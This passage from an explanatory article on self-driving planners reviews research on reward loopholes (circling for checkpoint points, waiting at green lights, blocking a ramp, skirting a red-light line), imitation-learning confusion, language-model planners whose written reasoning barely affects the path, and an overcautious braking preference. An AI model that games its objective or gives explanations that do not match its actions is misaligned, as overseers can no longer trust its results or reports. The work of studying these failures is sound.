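A loophole is a way to keep scoring without doing the job. Suppose a reward function gives 10 points each time the car passes a checkpoint and 100 points for reaching the destination. If there are four checkpoints around one block, each lap earns 40 points. After three laps the car has 120 points, more than it would get for arriving, and it can keep circling until the simulation ends.

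The engineers can close this loophole by rewarding the change in the remaining distance. If the car gains a point for every metre closer to the destination and loses a point for every metre further away, driving in a full circle earns it zero points overall. This kind of reward shaping can speed up learning without changing which driving scores highest. Knox and colleagues closely examined eight of the papers that used shaping, and none discussed whether its shaping was safe in this sense.

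Knox and colleagues found no blatant loophole, such as going in circles, in the published work on driving. They think this is because researchers usually design reward functions by trial and error. The researchers train a planner, see it do something absurd, change the formula and train again, so the worst loopholes disappear before publication. All eight groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way.

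*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the process unusually openly. A high reward for speed made the simulated vehicles accelerate until they crashed. With a lower reward, they eventually learned to change lanes to avoid collisions, but then kept switching back and forth when the lanes beside them were empty. The researchers added a constant reward for driving in the rightmost lane. This may have solved the problem on their simulated highway, but it is another reward for a habit, and elsewhere it could keep a car behind a slow truck. Knox and colleagues warn more generally that a reward formula tuned in one setting may have unknown effects in others.

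In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) retrained Roach, a popular planner from 2021, and found that it sometimes learned to wait at green lights. Roach's reward function compares the car's speed with a target speed set by hand-written rules. At a red light the target is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward at every time step. Lights in the CARLA simulator are often red for a long time and green only briefly, so a car that waits through a green light soon earns the full speed reward again.

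If a light is red for 30 seconds and then green for 5, a car that never moves earns the full speed reward about 86% of the time, and it cannot crash into anything. A planner early in training that tries to drive may earn much less. Many of the trained planners later stopped waiting through green lights, but they still slowed down as they approached one, in one example from 4 to 3 metres per second. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that this raised their chance of meeting the next red light.

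Stopping at a red light is a step toward the destination, but here it became more rewarding than driving on. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows mathematically how this can happen. If a formula gives even a small reward for an intermediate step, and the car can collect it repeatedly, the best policy may be to stay at that step forever.

### A car that never joins the highway

A reward function can also go wrong by measuring something that sounds like the goal but isn't. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this in a simulation of cars joining a highway from a ramp. A learned planner controlled the acceleration of the automated cars, and a standard model of human driving controlled the others. The true goal was a short average journey time with little acceleration and braking. In one version, the researchers replaced journey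 time with the average speed of all the cars.

Small neural networks learned to join the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and left them there. This raised the average speed, because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but the people in the stopped cars never reached their destinations.

Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If it joins, all 20 travel at 18 metres per second. If it stays put, the other 19 travel at 20, and the average speed is

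(19 × 20 + 0) / 20 = 19 metres per second,

which is higher. Over a 1 km stretch, though, joining gives every car a journey of about 56 seconds. If the car stays on the ramp, the others take 50 seconds each, but after five minutes it is still waiting, and the average is already 62.5 seconds.

Pan and colleagues tried nine flawed reward functions in four simulations, only one of which was about traffic. Five of the nine led to worse results by the true measure. In four of those five, including three in the traffic simulation, the behaviour changed abruptly once the network reached a certain size. A reward function could therefore have seemed fine in a test with a small network even though a larger network would exploit it.

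Most of the flawed measures rose and fell with the true one, but some still led to bad results. In the ramp example, however, average speed and the true measure tended to move in opposite directions, so comparing them could have given a warning. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad planners automatically by comparing their actions with those of a small planner that people had approved. In the ramp example, their best reported detector could tell a bad planner from an acceptable one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

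### Around the red line

Recent systems often learn by self-play, in which copies of the same planner control many of the cars in a simulation. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained planners this way on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they eventually want to use one in a real car. The reward function gave points for reaching waypoints along the route and keeping to the lane, and subtracted points for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration and running red lights.

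The simulator represented each traffic light as a coloured line across the lane into the intersection. A car that crossed a red line lost points. But the line did not extend across the oncoming lane, so some cars moved into that lane, drove around the end of the line and entered the intersection on red without a penalty. These cars followed the rule literally, but the penalty was meant to keep cars out of the intersection on red, and no attentive driver would use the wrong side of the road to get round a red light.

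Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations by one planner in CARLA and attributed 16% to this loophole. Most of the rest probably occurred because the training simulator and CARLA define a violation differently. The training simulator penalised a car for touching the line while the light was red, while CARLA also counted a car that had crossed the line before the light turned red but was not yet fully inside the intersection. The researchers suggest an extra penalty for driving through an intersection on red, whichever lane the car uses. They could not explain why Gigaflow, an earlier system with very similar rewards, ran so few red lights.

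Other faults came from what the formula left out. It had no term for stop signs, because the map did not distinguish them from the much more common yield signs, and a car should not stop at a yield sign on an empty road. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations the researchers watched, the car had no one to give way to. In 14%, it drove on without stopping and created a danger.

The researchers set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road to find out whether the cars had learned to yield anyway. The cars had learned to avoid each other, but not who should go first. There were no collisions, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way when the car on the side road should have. Hiding the yield lines from the planner changed the result in only one case.

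The formula had no term for letting pedestrians cross either. When someone was waiting at a crosswalk, the car stopped in 39% of cases. When someone was already crossing, it stopped before the crosswalk in 14% of cases, passed behind them in 71%, and drove in front of them in 15%.

To penalise a car for not yielding, the simulator would need to detect the failure, and Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to calculate this. A car may slow down because it is giving way, because there is a bend ahead or because the other car is so close that it has no choice. They suggest combining self-play with data from human drivers, from whom the planner could learn behaviour that is hard to put into a formula.

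### Fewer terms, fewer loopholes?

Jaeger and colleagues took a different approach and removed most of the separate rewards. In their system, CaRL, the reward at each time step is

r = RC × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T,

where RC is the percentage of the route that the car has just completed. Each factor p is 1 while the car keeps to a soft rule, such as the speed limit, and less than 1 while it breaks that rule. A serious failure such as a collision ends the trip. T is an extra penalty of 1 point for a collision or running a red light, and 0 otherwise.

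CaRL's reward gives the car at most 100 points for a route, so the car gains nothing by circling or by waiting at a green light. CaRL also collided far less often than earlier planners trained by reinforcement learning. But its reward function still fails the test that Knox and colleagues used, because it ranks a crash halfway along an otherwise perfect drive (50 − 1 = 49 points) above staying parked (0 points).

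This could matter if the car gets stuck. Suppose it has completed half the route and can only continue through a gap in fast traffic. If it waits for more than 90 seconds, the trip ends without a penalty but also without further points. If it goes and has a probability q of getting through, it can expect

50q − 1 × (1 − q)

more points, which is above zero whenever q is greater than about 2%. The formula therefore favours a manoeuvre with a 97% chance of a crash over waiting for good. Jaeger and colleagues do not report that CaRL takes such gambles, and it may rarely face one in the simulator. But the formula would not discourage them.

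Knox and colleagues use two taxi services to illustrate another problem with scoring progress by percentage. One always drops its passengers off halfway. The other takes them all the way on half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both complete 50% of the route on average, but most passengers would much prefer the second.

CaRL also still rewards one driving habit, keeping to the centre of the lane, by lowering the score as the car moves away from it. Without this penalty, the planner ignored the lanes and used the whole road. For nuPlan, which uses recorded traffic, Jaeger and colleagues had to allow half a metre of leeway because a car sometimes needs to move over for parked vehicles. They also had to add a bonus for every moment without a serious failure, because a nuPlan run always lasts 15 seconds and a car that finished its route early had no more points to lose. Without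 the bonus, the planners drove aggressively and took less care to avoid collisions.

Some developers use an existing quality score as the reward. In *STEER* (2026), the main reward is a benchmark score that combines safety, staying on the drivable area and progress. The developers don't have to choose their own weights, but testing on the same benchmark can no longer reveal a loophole in the score. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two loopholes in a score based on human ratings of planned paths. The score checks where the car would be after 3 and 5 seconds, so a path could swerve in between without losing points. It also takes the best match with any of up to three rated paths, so the planner can score well by matching whichever is easiest. For training, the researchers checked the position every second and combined the rated paths instead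 of taking the best match.

They identified both problems by examining the score, which takes less effort than waiting for a planner to exploit them. But no one has found a general method for writing a good reward function. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) still lists reducing safety, comfort, efficiency and compliance to a single number as a cause of bad driving.

### Would a heavy crash penalty stop the car from driving?

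The main argument for low crash penalties is that high ones can stop a car from learning to drive. A car crashes constantly early in training, and if every crash carries a large penalty, it first learns not to move. It then gathers no experience and never becomes good enough to earn more reward by driving than by standing still. Jaeger and colleagues kept their penalty at 1 point for this reason.

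The invented 10 km trip shows the difficulty. Suppose a beginner crashes halfway on three trips out of four. With the penalty of 150, its average return is

0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × (−100) = −50,

so parking is better. With the penalty of 10, its average is 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 40 = 55, and it keeps practising.

Experiments partly support the objection. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that a planner trained with penalties and no reward for progress ended up barely moving, and that large safety penalties in another formula often led to overcautious driving. The first result has more to do with the missing reward than with the size of the penalties, because standing still is the best possible policy when nothing rewards progress. Cars can also get stuck without a heavy crash penalty. In one experiment by Jaeger and colleagues, a car trained with Roach's reward function stood still on many routes because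 it earned points for its position and direction without driving anywhere.

Knox and colleagues reply that the penalty can change during training. Developers can start with a planner that already drives reasonably well, such as one trained to copy people, or they can start with a low penalty and raise it as the planner improves. Once the planner in the example crashes on only one trip in ten, its average return with the full penalty of 150 is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−100) = 80, so the reward favors continuing to drive. The final penalty should reflect the risk that people would accept on a real road.

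*Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (2026) uses a related method. In the first phase of training, the planner learns to make progress under relaxed constraints. In the second, the reward includes explicit safety terms, and a planned path that fails the safety check earns nothing from the planning reward. This changes the whole formula rather than gradually raising one penalty, but both methods teach the planner to move before applying the strict standard.

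The final penalty is harder to set. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every result of a trip in money, including delays, damage and the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation already does this for the risk of death, which it valued at $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. A common unit would make the trade-offs visible, though people would still disagree about the price of frightening a passenger or blocking an ambulance.

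A high penalty may also be less necessary than the indifference test suggests. Gigaflow's developers reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a car crashed or left the road. The version of its reward function used in Tartu subtracts at most 2 points for a collision at 36 km/h, the same number the car gains by reaching eight waypoints, which takes about 40 seconds. A planner can therefore learn to crash very rarely even when the penalty is small. But the other cars in Gigaflow's test were copies of the same planner, and people do not always react as the copies do.

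## What goes wrong when a car learns by copying drivers or reasons in words?

Engineers who train a planner by imitation learning do not have to write a formula for good driving. They record people driving and train the planner to do what the driver did. Each record pairs an observation o, such as a camera image and the car's speed, with the driver's action a. Training adjusts the planner π to make the total error

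ℓ(π(o₁), a₁) + ℓ(π(o₂), a₂) + …

as small as possible, where ℓ measures how far the planner's action is from the driver's.

Jain and colleagues expected this method to replace hand-written rules, because the recordings already contain the driver's choices. If drivers cross a solid line to get round a parked van, the planner can learn to do the same without anyone writing an exception. Performance would then improve with more data rather than more rules.

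A recording of a driver's actions does not include the reasons for them. A planner can match those actions for the wrong reason, and the error formula will give it the same score as a planner that matches them for the right reason.

### Braking because the brake light is on

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with an imaginary car. Its camera films the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the driver brakes for a pedestrian and the light comes on. A planner trained on these images may learn to brake when the light is on, instead of when a pedestrian appears. If the engineers cover the dashboard, the same planner learns to respond to the pedestrian.

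An example with invented numbers shows how well the false rule can score. Suppose the camera takes ten images a second, the driver brakes for three seconds in every minute, and the light comes on one image after the driver presses the pedal. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong for one image when the driver starts braking and one when the driver stops. With two mistakes in 600 images, the planner matches the driver 99.7% of the time. But on the road it never brakes, because the light only comes on once the car is already braking.

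This problem is called causal confusion. It fits the definition of a literal action because the encoded objective was to match the driver, and the planner does so almost perfectly.

De Haan and colleagues used the dashboard only as an illustration. Their experiments used two simple control tasks and three Atari video games, and they added the player's previous action to what the model could observe. In the games, it appeared as a small number on the screen. Models that could see the previous action needed many more demonstrations to play as well as models that couldn't, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves better on recordings set aside for checking but scored lower when they played, so a developer who relied on that check would have picked the worse model.

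de Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment in the game Grand Theft Auto V. A planner that received the car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better than one that did not. When the two drove, it covered only about half the distance and had about twice as many collisions, though results varied widely between runs.

Finding the true cause requires changing one thing and leaving the rest alone. Switching the brake light on by hand would not make a human driver brake, so the light cannot be why drivers brake. De Haan and colleagues automated a similar test. They trained one network that could work with any selection of its inputs, ran it with different selections, and kept the selections that performed best. In the two control tasks, this recovered most of the lost performance within tens of trial runs. They did not test it on driving, where the trial runs would have to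 take place in a simulator because with some selections the car would ignore pedestrians.

### Why a stopped car stays stopped

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found a similar false rule in the CARLA driving simulator. Their planner learned from an automated expert driver that knew the exact position of everything around it. The planner received a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command.

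The simulator saved a record every tenth of a second. If the expert waits 30 seconds at a red light, the simulator saves 300 records with a speed of zero, and the car starts to move only in the last one. The rule "if the car is stationary, stay stationary" is right in 299 of those 300 records. When the planner follows this rule, the speed stays at zero, so the rule continues to apply. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

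More data made it worse in unfamiliar surroundings. These are the results on roads with no other traffic:

| Test | After 10 hours of data | After 100 hours of data |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar town and weather: routes completed | 97% | 96% |
| Familiar town and weather: ran out of time | 1% | 2% |
| New town and weather: routes completed | 91% | 55% |
| New town and weather: ran out of time | 4% | 42% |

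A car can run out of time for other reasons, but Codevilla and colleagues separately counted the runs in which it stood still for at least the last eight seconds. These also became more common with more data. All 100 hours came from one small town with 2.9 km of road, so the later hours added little variety. The result is a reason to be wary of collecting more of the same data, but it doesn't show what would happen with recordings from thousands of drivers in many cities.

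To reduce this problem, the researchers also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the camera image. This made it rely less on the speed reading and more on visible signs of motion, such as free space ahead or the state of a traffic light. On empty roads in the new town and weather, the share of routes completed rose from 66% to 90%, though the car still sometimes failed to move off.

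### Have more data and closed-loop training solved the problem?

Recent papers still treat causal confusion as unsolved. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) calls it a persistent challenge for imitation learning. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), a robotics paper, notes that nearly every case has needed its own fix and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another. It also explains why more data may not help. If a model can get the right answer by copying one of its inputs, copying solves the training problem perfectly, however much data there is. In the brake light example, another million hours of driving would contain the same link between the light and the brake.

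*Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem similar to the brake light example. The researchers further trained a published planner on a 51-minute human drive in the test vehicle. One of the planner's inputs was the car's current acceleration, which shows whether the driver has begun to brake. The planner learned to slow down in response to this number instead of the scene. The researchers discovered this by changing the acceleration while keeping the camera images the same. They then set the acceleration input to zero in half of the training examples and added random noise to it in the rest, so the planner could no longer rely on it.

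Next, they trained the planner in several ways and tested each version in 90 simulated four-second events. The original planner had produced a bad plan in half of these events.

| Training | Success | Collisions at fault | Stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 82.2% | 4.4% | 10.0% |
| Copying the human drive | 84.4% | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| Copying, then a reward for the whole planned path | 78.1% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
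| Copying, then a reward for the path actually driven | 95.2% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| Reward for the path actually driven, without copying | 84.8% | 0.7% | 14.1% |

Copying ended the stalls but increased the collisions. The planner carries out roughly the first half second of each plan, then plans again. After copying, the first part of each plan was on average 0.64 m/s faster than the car's current speed. That error is tiny in a single plan, but the next plan starts from the higher speed. If nothing made the planner slow down, seven plans in a row would add about 4.5 m/s (16 km/h) in less than four seconds. The error barely affected a reward based on the whole planned path, but a reward based on the path that resulted from repeated planning corrected it.

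In that last method, the planner's earlier decisions determined the car's speed, but the camera images still came from the recording. Full closed-loop training, which also generated new images, reached a similar success rate of 93.0%, but each training run took about 19 times as long. So closed-loop training does help, as Jain and colleagues predicted. It did not stop the stalls by itself, since they became slightly more common when Zhu and colleagues left out the copying stage. Four seconds is also too short to tell whether a stalled car would eventually have moved off.

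Some tests have rewarded stalling. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) examined Bench2Drive, a widely used closed-loop benchmark. Its comfort score checked each second for sudden movements, and a stationary car makes none. Across eight learned planners, the score correlated at 0.97 with time spent standing still. When the researchers scored comfort per metre driven, the correlation fell to 0.06.

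### A language model in a tight gap

Many newer planners include a vision-language model, like the one that warns Waymo's cars of a burning vehicle. Developers hope its general knowledge will help in situations that are rare in driving data. The model can also write down its reasoning, which should make its choices easier to check.

*PRIMA* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the general-purpose model GPT-4o in this way. GPT-4o receives a map-like picture of the scene from above and a written description of nearby road users. It describes the situation, selects three possible actions, such as "accelerate and change to the right lane", and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1. A separate program generates paths for each action and scores them for safety, progress and comfort. PRIMA then multiplies each path's score by the confidence for its action, along with a smaller factor for how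 closely the path follows that action, and takes the path with the highest result.

This can free a car that a fixed scoring formula would leave stuck. In one simulated scene, a planner without the language model braked for a pedestrian standing in the lane and then stayed behind them, while PRIMA moved into the clear lane to the right. In another, only PRIMA drove on after the pedestrian had walked away.

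In another scenario, a vehicle, a pedestrian or cyclist, and a traffic cone left PRIMA only a narrow gap. The human driver in the original recording had driven straight through it, but the language model strongly favoured slowing down, and the car got stuck.

The multiplication can make such a preference hard to overcome. In an invented example that ignores the smaller factor, the model gives slowing down a confidence of 0.9 and a path score of 0.6, while driving on gets 0.4 and 0.8. The products are 0.54 and 0.32, so the car slows down even though the path for driving on scored better. In the real case, the path program was also at fault, because it did not find a way through that was both quick and safe. Yao and colleagues conclude that the model needs more experience of such situations and that the path program needs improvement.

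PRIMA was also too slow for a real car. It was meant to decide every two seconds, but the language model took nearly five, so the simulator paused while it worked. A faster version without written reasoning took about 0.15 seconds per decision. It did almost as well in difficult tests where other vehicles reacted to the car, but clearly worse where they only replayed recorded movements. The two versions differed in other ways too, so we can't tell from these results how much the written reasoning helped.

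### Does the car do what its reasoning says?

A written explanation is useful as a check only if it affects the driving. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, tested this with NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, a model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. They created pairs of simulated scenes that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle stood in the car's lane. When the obstacle was present, 58% of the planned paths ran into it.

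The model had detected the obstacle, because a simple classifier could tell from the model's internal image data, almost without error, whether one was there. The model could also plan to brake, but it usually did so too late.

The researchers then removed or changed one input at a time to find out what determined the car's planned speed. Removing the record of its recent motion changed the plan about ten times as much as blanking out the cameras. Replacing the written reasoning had the smallest effect of all. In a separate test, they turned a stopped vehicle sideways, 8 m ahead of the car. The share of explanations that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 m. (Turning the vehicle also changed the camera image, so this test is weaker evidence about the reasoning.)

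The same weakness led to simulated crashes when the model could replan continuously. In 24 scenes, the car had to brake to avoid a vehicle that stopped in front of it. The car slowed by about 2 m/s on average and hit the vehicle in 13 of the scenes.

This is almost the reverse of the inertia problem, because here a moving car tends to keep moving. Cercola and colleagues examined the finished model, so they cannot say how it learned this. They explain that tests on recorded driving can miss this behaviour because human drivers usually slow down early, so the recordings contain few moments when a car is still moving fast towards a stationary obstacle.

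Training a model to reason more thoroughly may only make it more cautious. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) studied five small vision-language models using videos of traffic accidents. They trained one version of each model to explain what would have prevented the accident before choosing to stop, slow down or keep its speed. Another version chose without explaining first. In the model that changed most, explaining first raised the share of correct decisions from 22% to 46% when the car should stop, but lowered it from 59% to 45% when the car should keep its speed.

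Oh and Lee also hid objects in the videos. People changed their decision only when the hidden object had caused the accident, while the models changed theirs about as often when the object was irrelevant as when it was relevant. Much of the apparent gain in judgement therefore looks like a general preference for braking, which has the same drawback as a safety margin that is too wide everywhere.

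An instruction in words can also have too little effect. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* cites studies of robot arms in which models acted on the camera view regardless of their instructions. A car with the same fault might not stop when a passenger asks it to.

### Which mistakes do learned planners share with written rules?

Learned planners pick up some human judgement. Codevilla and colleagues' planner learned to react to other vehicles and to stop at many red lights without anyone programming those reactions. Copying a human drive also ended the stalls in Zhu and colleagues' short tests. But such planners don't always avoid literal errors.

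Systems that copy drivers or reason in words share some of these errors with hand-written rules. A situation that is rare in the recordings is much like an exception that nobody wrote down. Engineers still write the code around a learned model, and the thresholds in that code can fail as they do in hand-written rules. In one simulated left turn, an oncoming vehicle was 33 m away, just beyond PRIMA's fixed perception range of 30 m. The language model confidently chose to accelerate, and by its next decision the car no longer had room to avoid a crash.

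Other errors come from the learning itself, such as braking because the brake light is on, which no engineer would write as a rule. Codevilla and colleagues found that their planner also reacted better to cars of common models and colours than to unusual ones. When they trained it twice on the same data and changed only the random starting conditions, one version was more likely to hit other vehicles and the other tended to stop when there was no danger.

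These errors are also harder to find. Wan and colleagues could read Autoware's code and confirm that the car would never move. With a learned planner, researchers have to change one input at a time and see what happens, and they may never think to test the input that matters. The planner's written explanation is a poor substitute for readable code, as the Alpamayo tests showed.

Defenders of learned planners can reply that many of these results come from small models or limited data, and that companies can train on far more varied driving. More variety should help where it breaks a false link, for example by including many cars that move off from a standstill in different surroundings. It helps less when an input such as acceleration always reveals the driver's action. Commercial cars may also have a separate layer that rejects dangerous paths, so a planner's error won't necessarily affect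 how the car drives.

Cercola and colleagues tried a remedy of that kind. Without retraining Alpamayo, they added a penalty that steered the car's path away from the obstacle while the model was generating the path. When they supplied the obstacle's exact position, the car avoided all the collisions in the 24 braking scenes. In other simulated scenes, set in places held back for testing, they estimated the position from the model's own image data. The share of paths that hit an obstacle fell from 65% to 12%, or to 6% with the exact position. The penalty is, in effect, a hand-written rule added to a learned planner. The researchers have not yet found a reliable way to decide which objects should trigger the rule in unfamiliar surroundings. If the rule responds to a harmless object, the car may brake for no reason.

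## Do rule-based or learned planners cope better with unusual situations?

Rule-based planners fail when a situation calls for an exception nobody wrote, while learned planners struggle if their training recordings contain too few examples of it. To compare the two, researchers have to run both through the same scenes and score them the same way. Many use nuPlan, a large collection of recorded drives with a simulator built around it.

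### How nuPlan tests a planner

For *Towards learning-based planning*, Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) recorded 1,282 hours of manual driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Software located the other road users in the recordings and sorted the scenes into 73 types. In a test, the planner takes over the car for 15 seconds. It receives a detailed map and the positions of the surrounding road users, so the test largely leaves out perception errors.

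In an open-loop test, the simulator replays a recording of a human driving and measures how far the planner's intended path is from the human's. The plan has no effect on the car. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the plan, and the next plan starts from wherever the car ends up.

The two tests can rank planners in opposite orders. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, trained a small neural network to predict the human driver's path from the centre line of the route and the car's own recent motion. The network ignored all other traffic, yet it got the best open-loop score of all the planners they compared, 86 out of 100. In the closed loop, where it drove the car itself, it scored 54. A simple rule-based planner scored 38 in the open loop and 77 in the closed loop. In one scene, the network's small errors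 added up until the car left the road, while the rule-based planner chose a different lane from the human but drove safely.

The closed-loop score has two parts. Four checks act as multipliers: no collision that is the car's fault, staying on the drivable area, not driving against traffic, and making some progress. A car that passes a check gets 1 and a car that fails gets 0, or sometimes 0.5. The simulator multiplies these by a weighted average of four marks between 0 and 1:

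(5 × distance from danger + 5 × progress + 4 × speed limit + 2 × comfort) / 16.

A car that makes only 60% of the expected progress but does everything else perfectly scores 14/16, or 87.5 out of 100. A car that is at fault for hitting someone usually scores 0. A car that spends more than a short distance in the oncoming lane loses half its score or all of it, and the test makes no exception for passing a van that blocks the road.

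### A formula for following the car ahead

The simple rule-based planner was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It calculates a car's acceleration from its speed and the vehicle in front:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)²]

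s* = s₀ + v × T + v × Δv / (2 × √(a × b))

The values in this table are for an invented example, in which a car approaches a parked van on a city street:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Current speed | 10 m/s |
| v₀ | Desired speed on an empty road | 15 m/s |
| Δv | Speed at which the car is closing in on the vehicle ahead | 10 m/s |
| s | Gap to the vehicle ahead | 30 m |
| s* | Desired gap at this moment | calculated |
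| s₀ | Smallest gap when stationary | 2 m |
| T | Time gap to keep while following | 1.5 s |
| a | Maximum acceleration | 2 m/s² |
| b | Comfortable braking | 2 m/s² |
| δ | How soon the acceleration tails off near the desired speed | 4 |

The desired gap is 2 + 15 + 25 = 42 m, but the real gap is only 30 m. The acceleration is therefore

2 × [1 − (10/15)⁴ − (42/30)²] = 2 × [1 − 0.20 − 1.96] ≈ −2.3 m/s²,

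and the car brakes fairly firmly.

Once the car has stopped 2 m behind the van, v and Δv are both zero, so the desired gap is also 2 m. The formula then gives an acceleration of 2 × [1 − 0 − 1] = 0, which stays at zero because the van does not move. The formula has no term for the next lane, the car's sideways position or the time it has already waited, so a car that relies on it alone will wait behind the van indefinitely. Treiber and colleagues deliberately limited their work to a single lane and to traffic in which lane changes do not matter.

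### Fifteen candidate paths

Dauner and colleagues built a better planner around this formula and called it PDM-Closed. It works in five steps:

1. It searches the map for a sequence of lanes along the route and takes their centre line.
2. It predicts that every other road user will keep moving at the same speed in the same direction.
3. It uses the IDM to generate 15 candidate paths, one for each combination of five target speeds (20% to 100% of the speed limit) and three sideways positions (on the centre line, or 1 m to either side).
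4. It simulates how the car would actually move over the next four seconds if it tried to follow each candidate.
5. It scores the results for safety, progress, comfort and obedience to traffic rules, and takes the best. If even the best would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop.

On 1,118 nuPlan scenes in which the other vehicles react to the car, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored 92, the simpler rule-based planner IDM scored 77, and the best learned planner in the comparison scored 72. A version of PDM-Closed with a learned addition won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams. The addition changed only the later part of each plan, which helped in the open-loop part of the contest but had little influence on the driving.

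These results contradicted a common argument for learned planners, that rules do not carry over to new situations. But PDM-Closed had two advantages. Its designers gave it a scoring formula that closely resembles nuPlan's, so it directly optimised for a high score. It also generates its paths with the IDM, which controlled the other vehicles in the simulation. Karnchanachari and colleagues acknowledge that using the IDM to control those vehicles may have unfairly favoured the IDM as a planner, and the same concern applies to PDM-Closed.

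### More realistic traffic

In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested how much the simulated traffic mattered. They replaced the IDM with a learned model for the vehicles most likely to interact with the self-driving car and let the rest follow their recorded paths. The learned vehicles can swerve slightly to make room, give way at a junction or cut in, whereas IDM vehicles always keep to the centre of their lane and respond only to what is ahead.

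Peng and colleagues used a random selection of scenes and a set of hard ones:

| Planner | Random scenes, IDM traffic | Random scenes, learned traffic | Hard scenes, IDM traffic | Hard scenes, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 72.4 | 70.8 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| PDM-Closed | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
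| Replay of the human driver | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

Changing the traffic reversed the ranking of the rule-based and learned planners in the hard scenes. In the random scenes, PDM-Closed stayed ahead of Diffusion-Planner, but its lead shrank from about eight points to two.

The last row suggests how artificial the old traffic was. A replay of the human driver's route and speed scored only 76 among IDM vehicles, 16 points less than PDM-Closed, but 94 in the new traffic. Part of that rise is unsurprising, because many vehicles in the new version move as they did when the human was driving.

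The hard scenes also put PDM-Closed at a disadvantage against any planner with different weaknesses, because researchers selected them for its poor performance. The learned traffic may favour learned planners. It comes from a diffusion transformer, a type of neural network that Diffusion-Planner also uses, so the two may make similar assumptions about how people drive. However, one older learned planner did slightly worse in the new traffic.

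### Scenes that recordings rarely contain

Even the hard nuPlan scenes are mostly ordinary traffic. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) examined the 51 of 1,118 standard scenes in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. In 20 of them, the simulation was at fault, such as when the car started off the road or an object appeared right in front of it. In eight, the simulated traffic did something unrealistically dangerous, such as running a red light. Another 13 involved basic mistakes, such as getting stuck at a stop line. The other ten were collisions with pedestrians or merging vehicles, and several of those also stemmed more from how the simulator moves other road users than from any unusual situation.

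Hallgarten and colleagues therefore built interPlan, a set of 80 scenes based on nuPlan recordings, with ten scenes of each of eight types. They added traffic cones, crashed cars, parked vehicles and pedestrians who step into the road as the car approaches, or moved the destination so that the car had to change lanes. A car that gets stuck in front of an obstacle scores zero. When the car can only get past by using the oncoming lane, interPlan doesn't penalize it for driving against traffic, which is the exception that nuPlan lacks.

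PDM-Closed again did best among the existing planners, but its score fell from 92 to 42. The IDM scored 31 overall and zero for construction zones, accidents and parked vehicles, as its formula would suggest. The best learned planners reached 25. Most planners scored zero at accident sites, where PDM-Closed stopped in front of the wrecks. A human driver knows that crashed cars will not move, but the rule-based planners had no rule for this, and the learned planners' training recordings contained few such scenes, if any.

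Some of PDM-Closed's failures follow directly from its 15 candidate paths. It scored 74 when it only had to move over slightly for a parked vehicle, because a shift of 1 m was often enough. When it had to use the oncoming lane to overtake, it scored 9 and got past the parked vehicle only in the easiest of the ten scenes, which had no oncoming traffic. In the 30 scenes that required a lane change, it never reached the correct lane, because all its candidate paths follow the same lane. It caused no collisions in those scenes and still scored 62, because a safe and comfortable drive in the wrong lane gets most of the points.

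PDM-Closed did worse than the plain IDM (48 against 66) when pedestrians stepped into the road. Hallgarten and colleagues point out that PDM-Closed looked only two seconds ahead when it compared possible speeds. In two scenes, a collision was already unavoidable by the time the pedestrian came within that range. In another, it swerved around the pedestrians at high speed when it should have stopped to let them cross.

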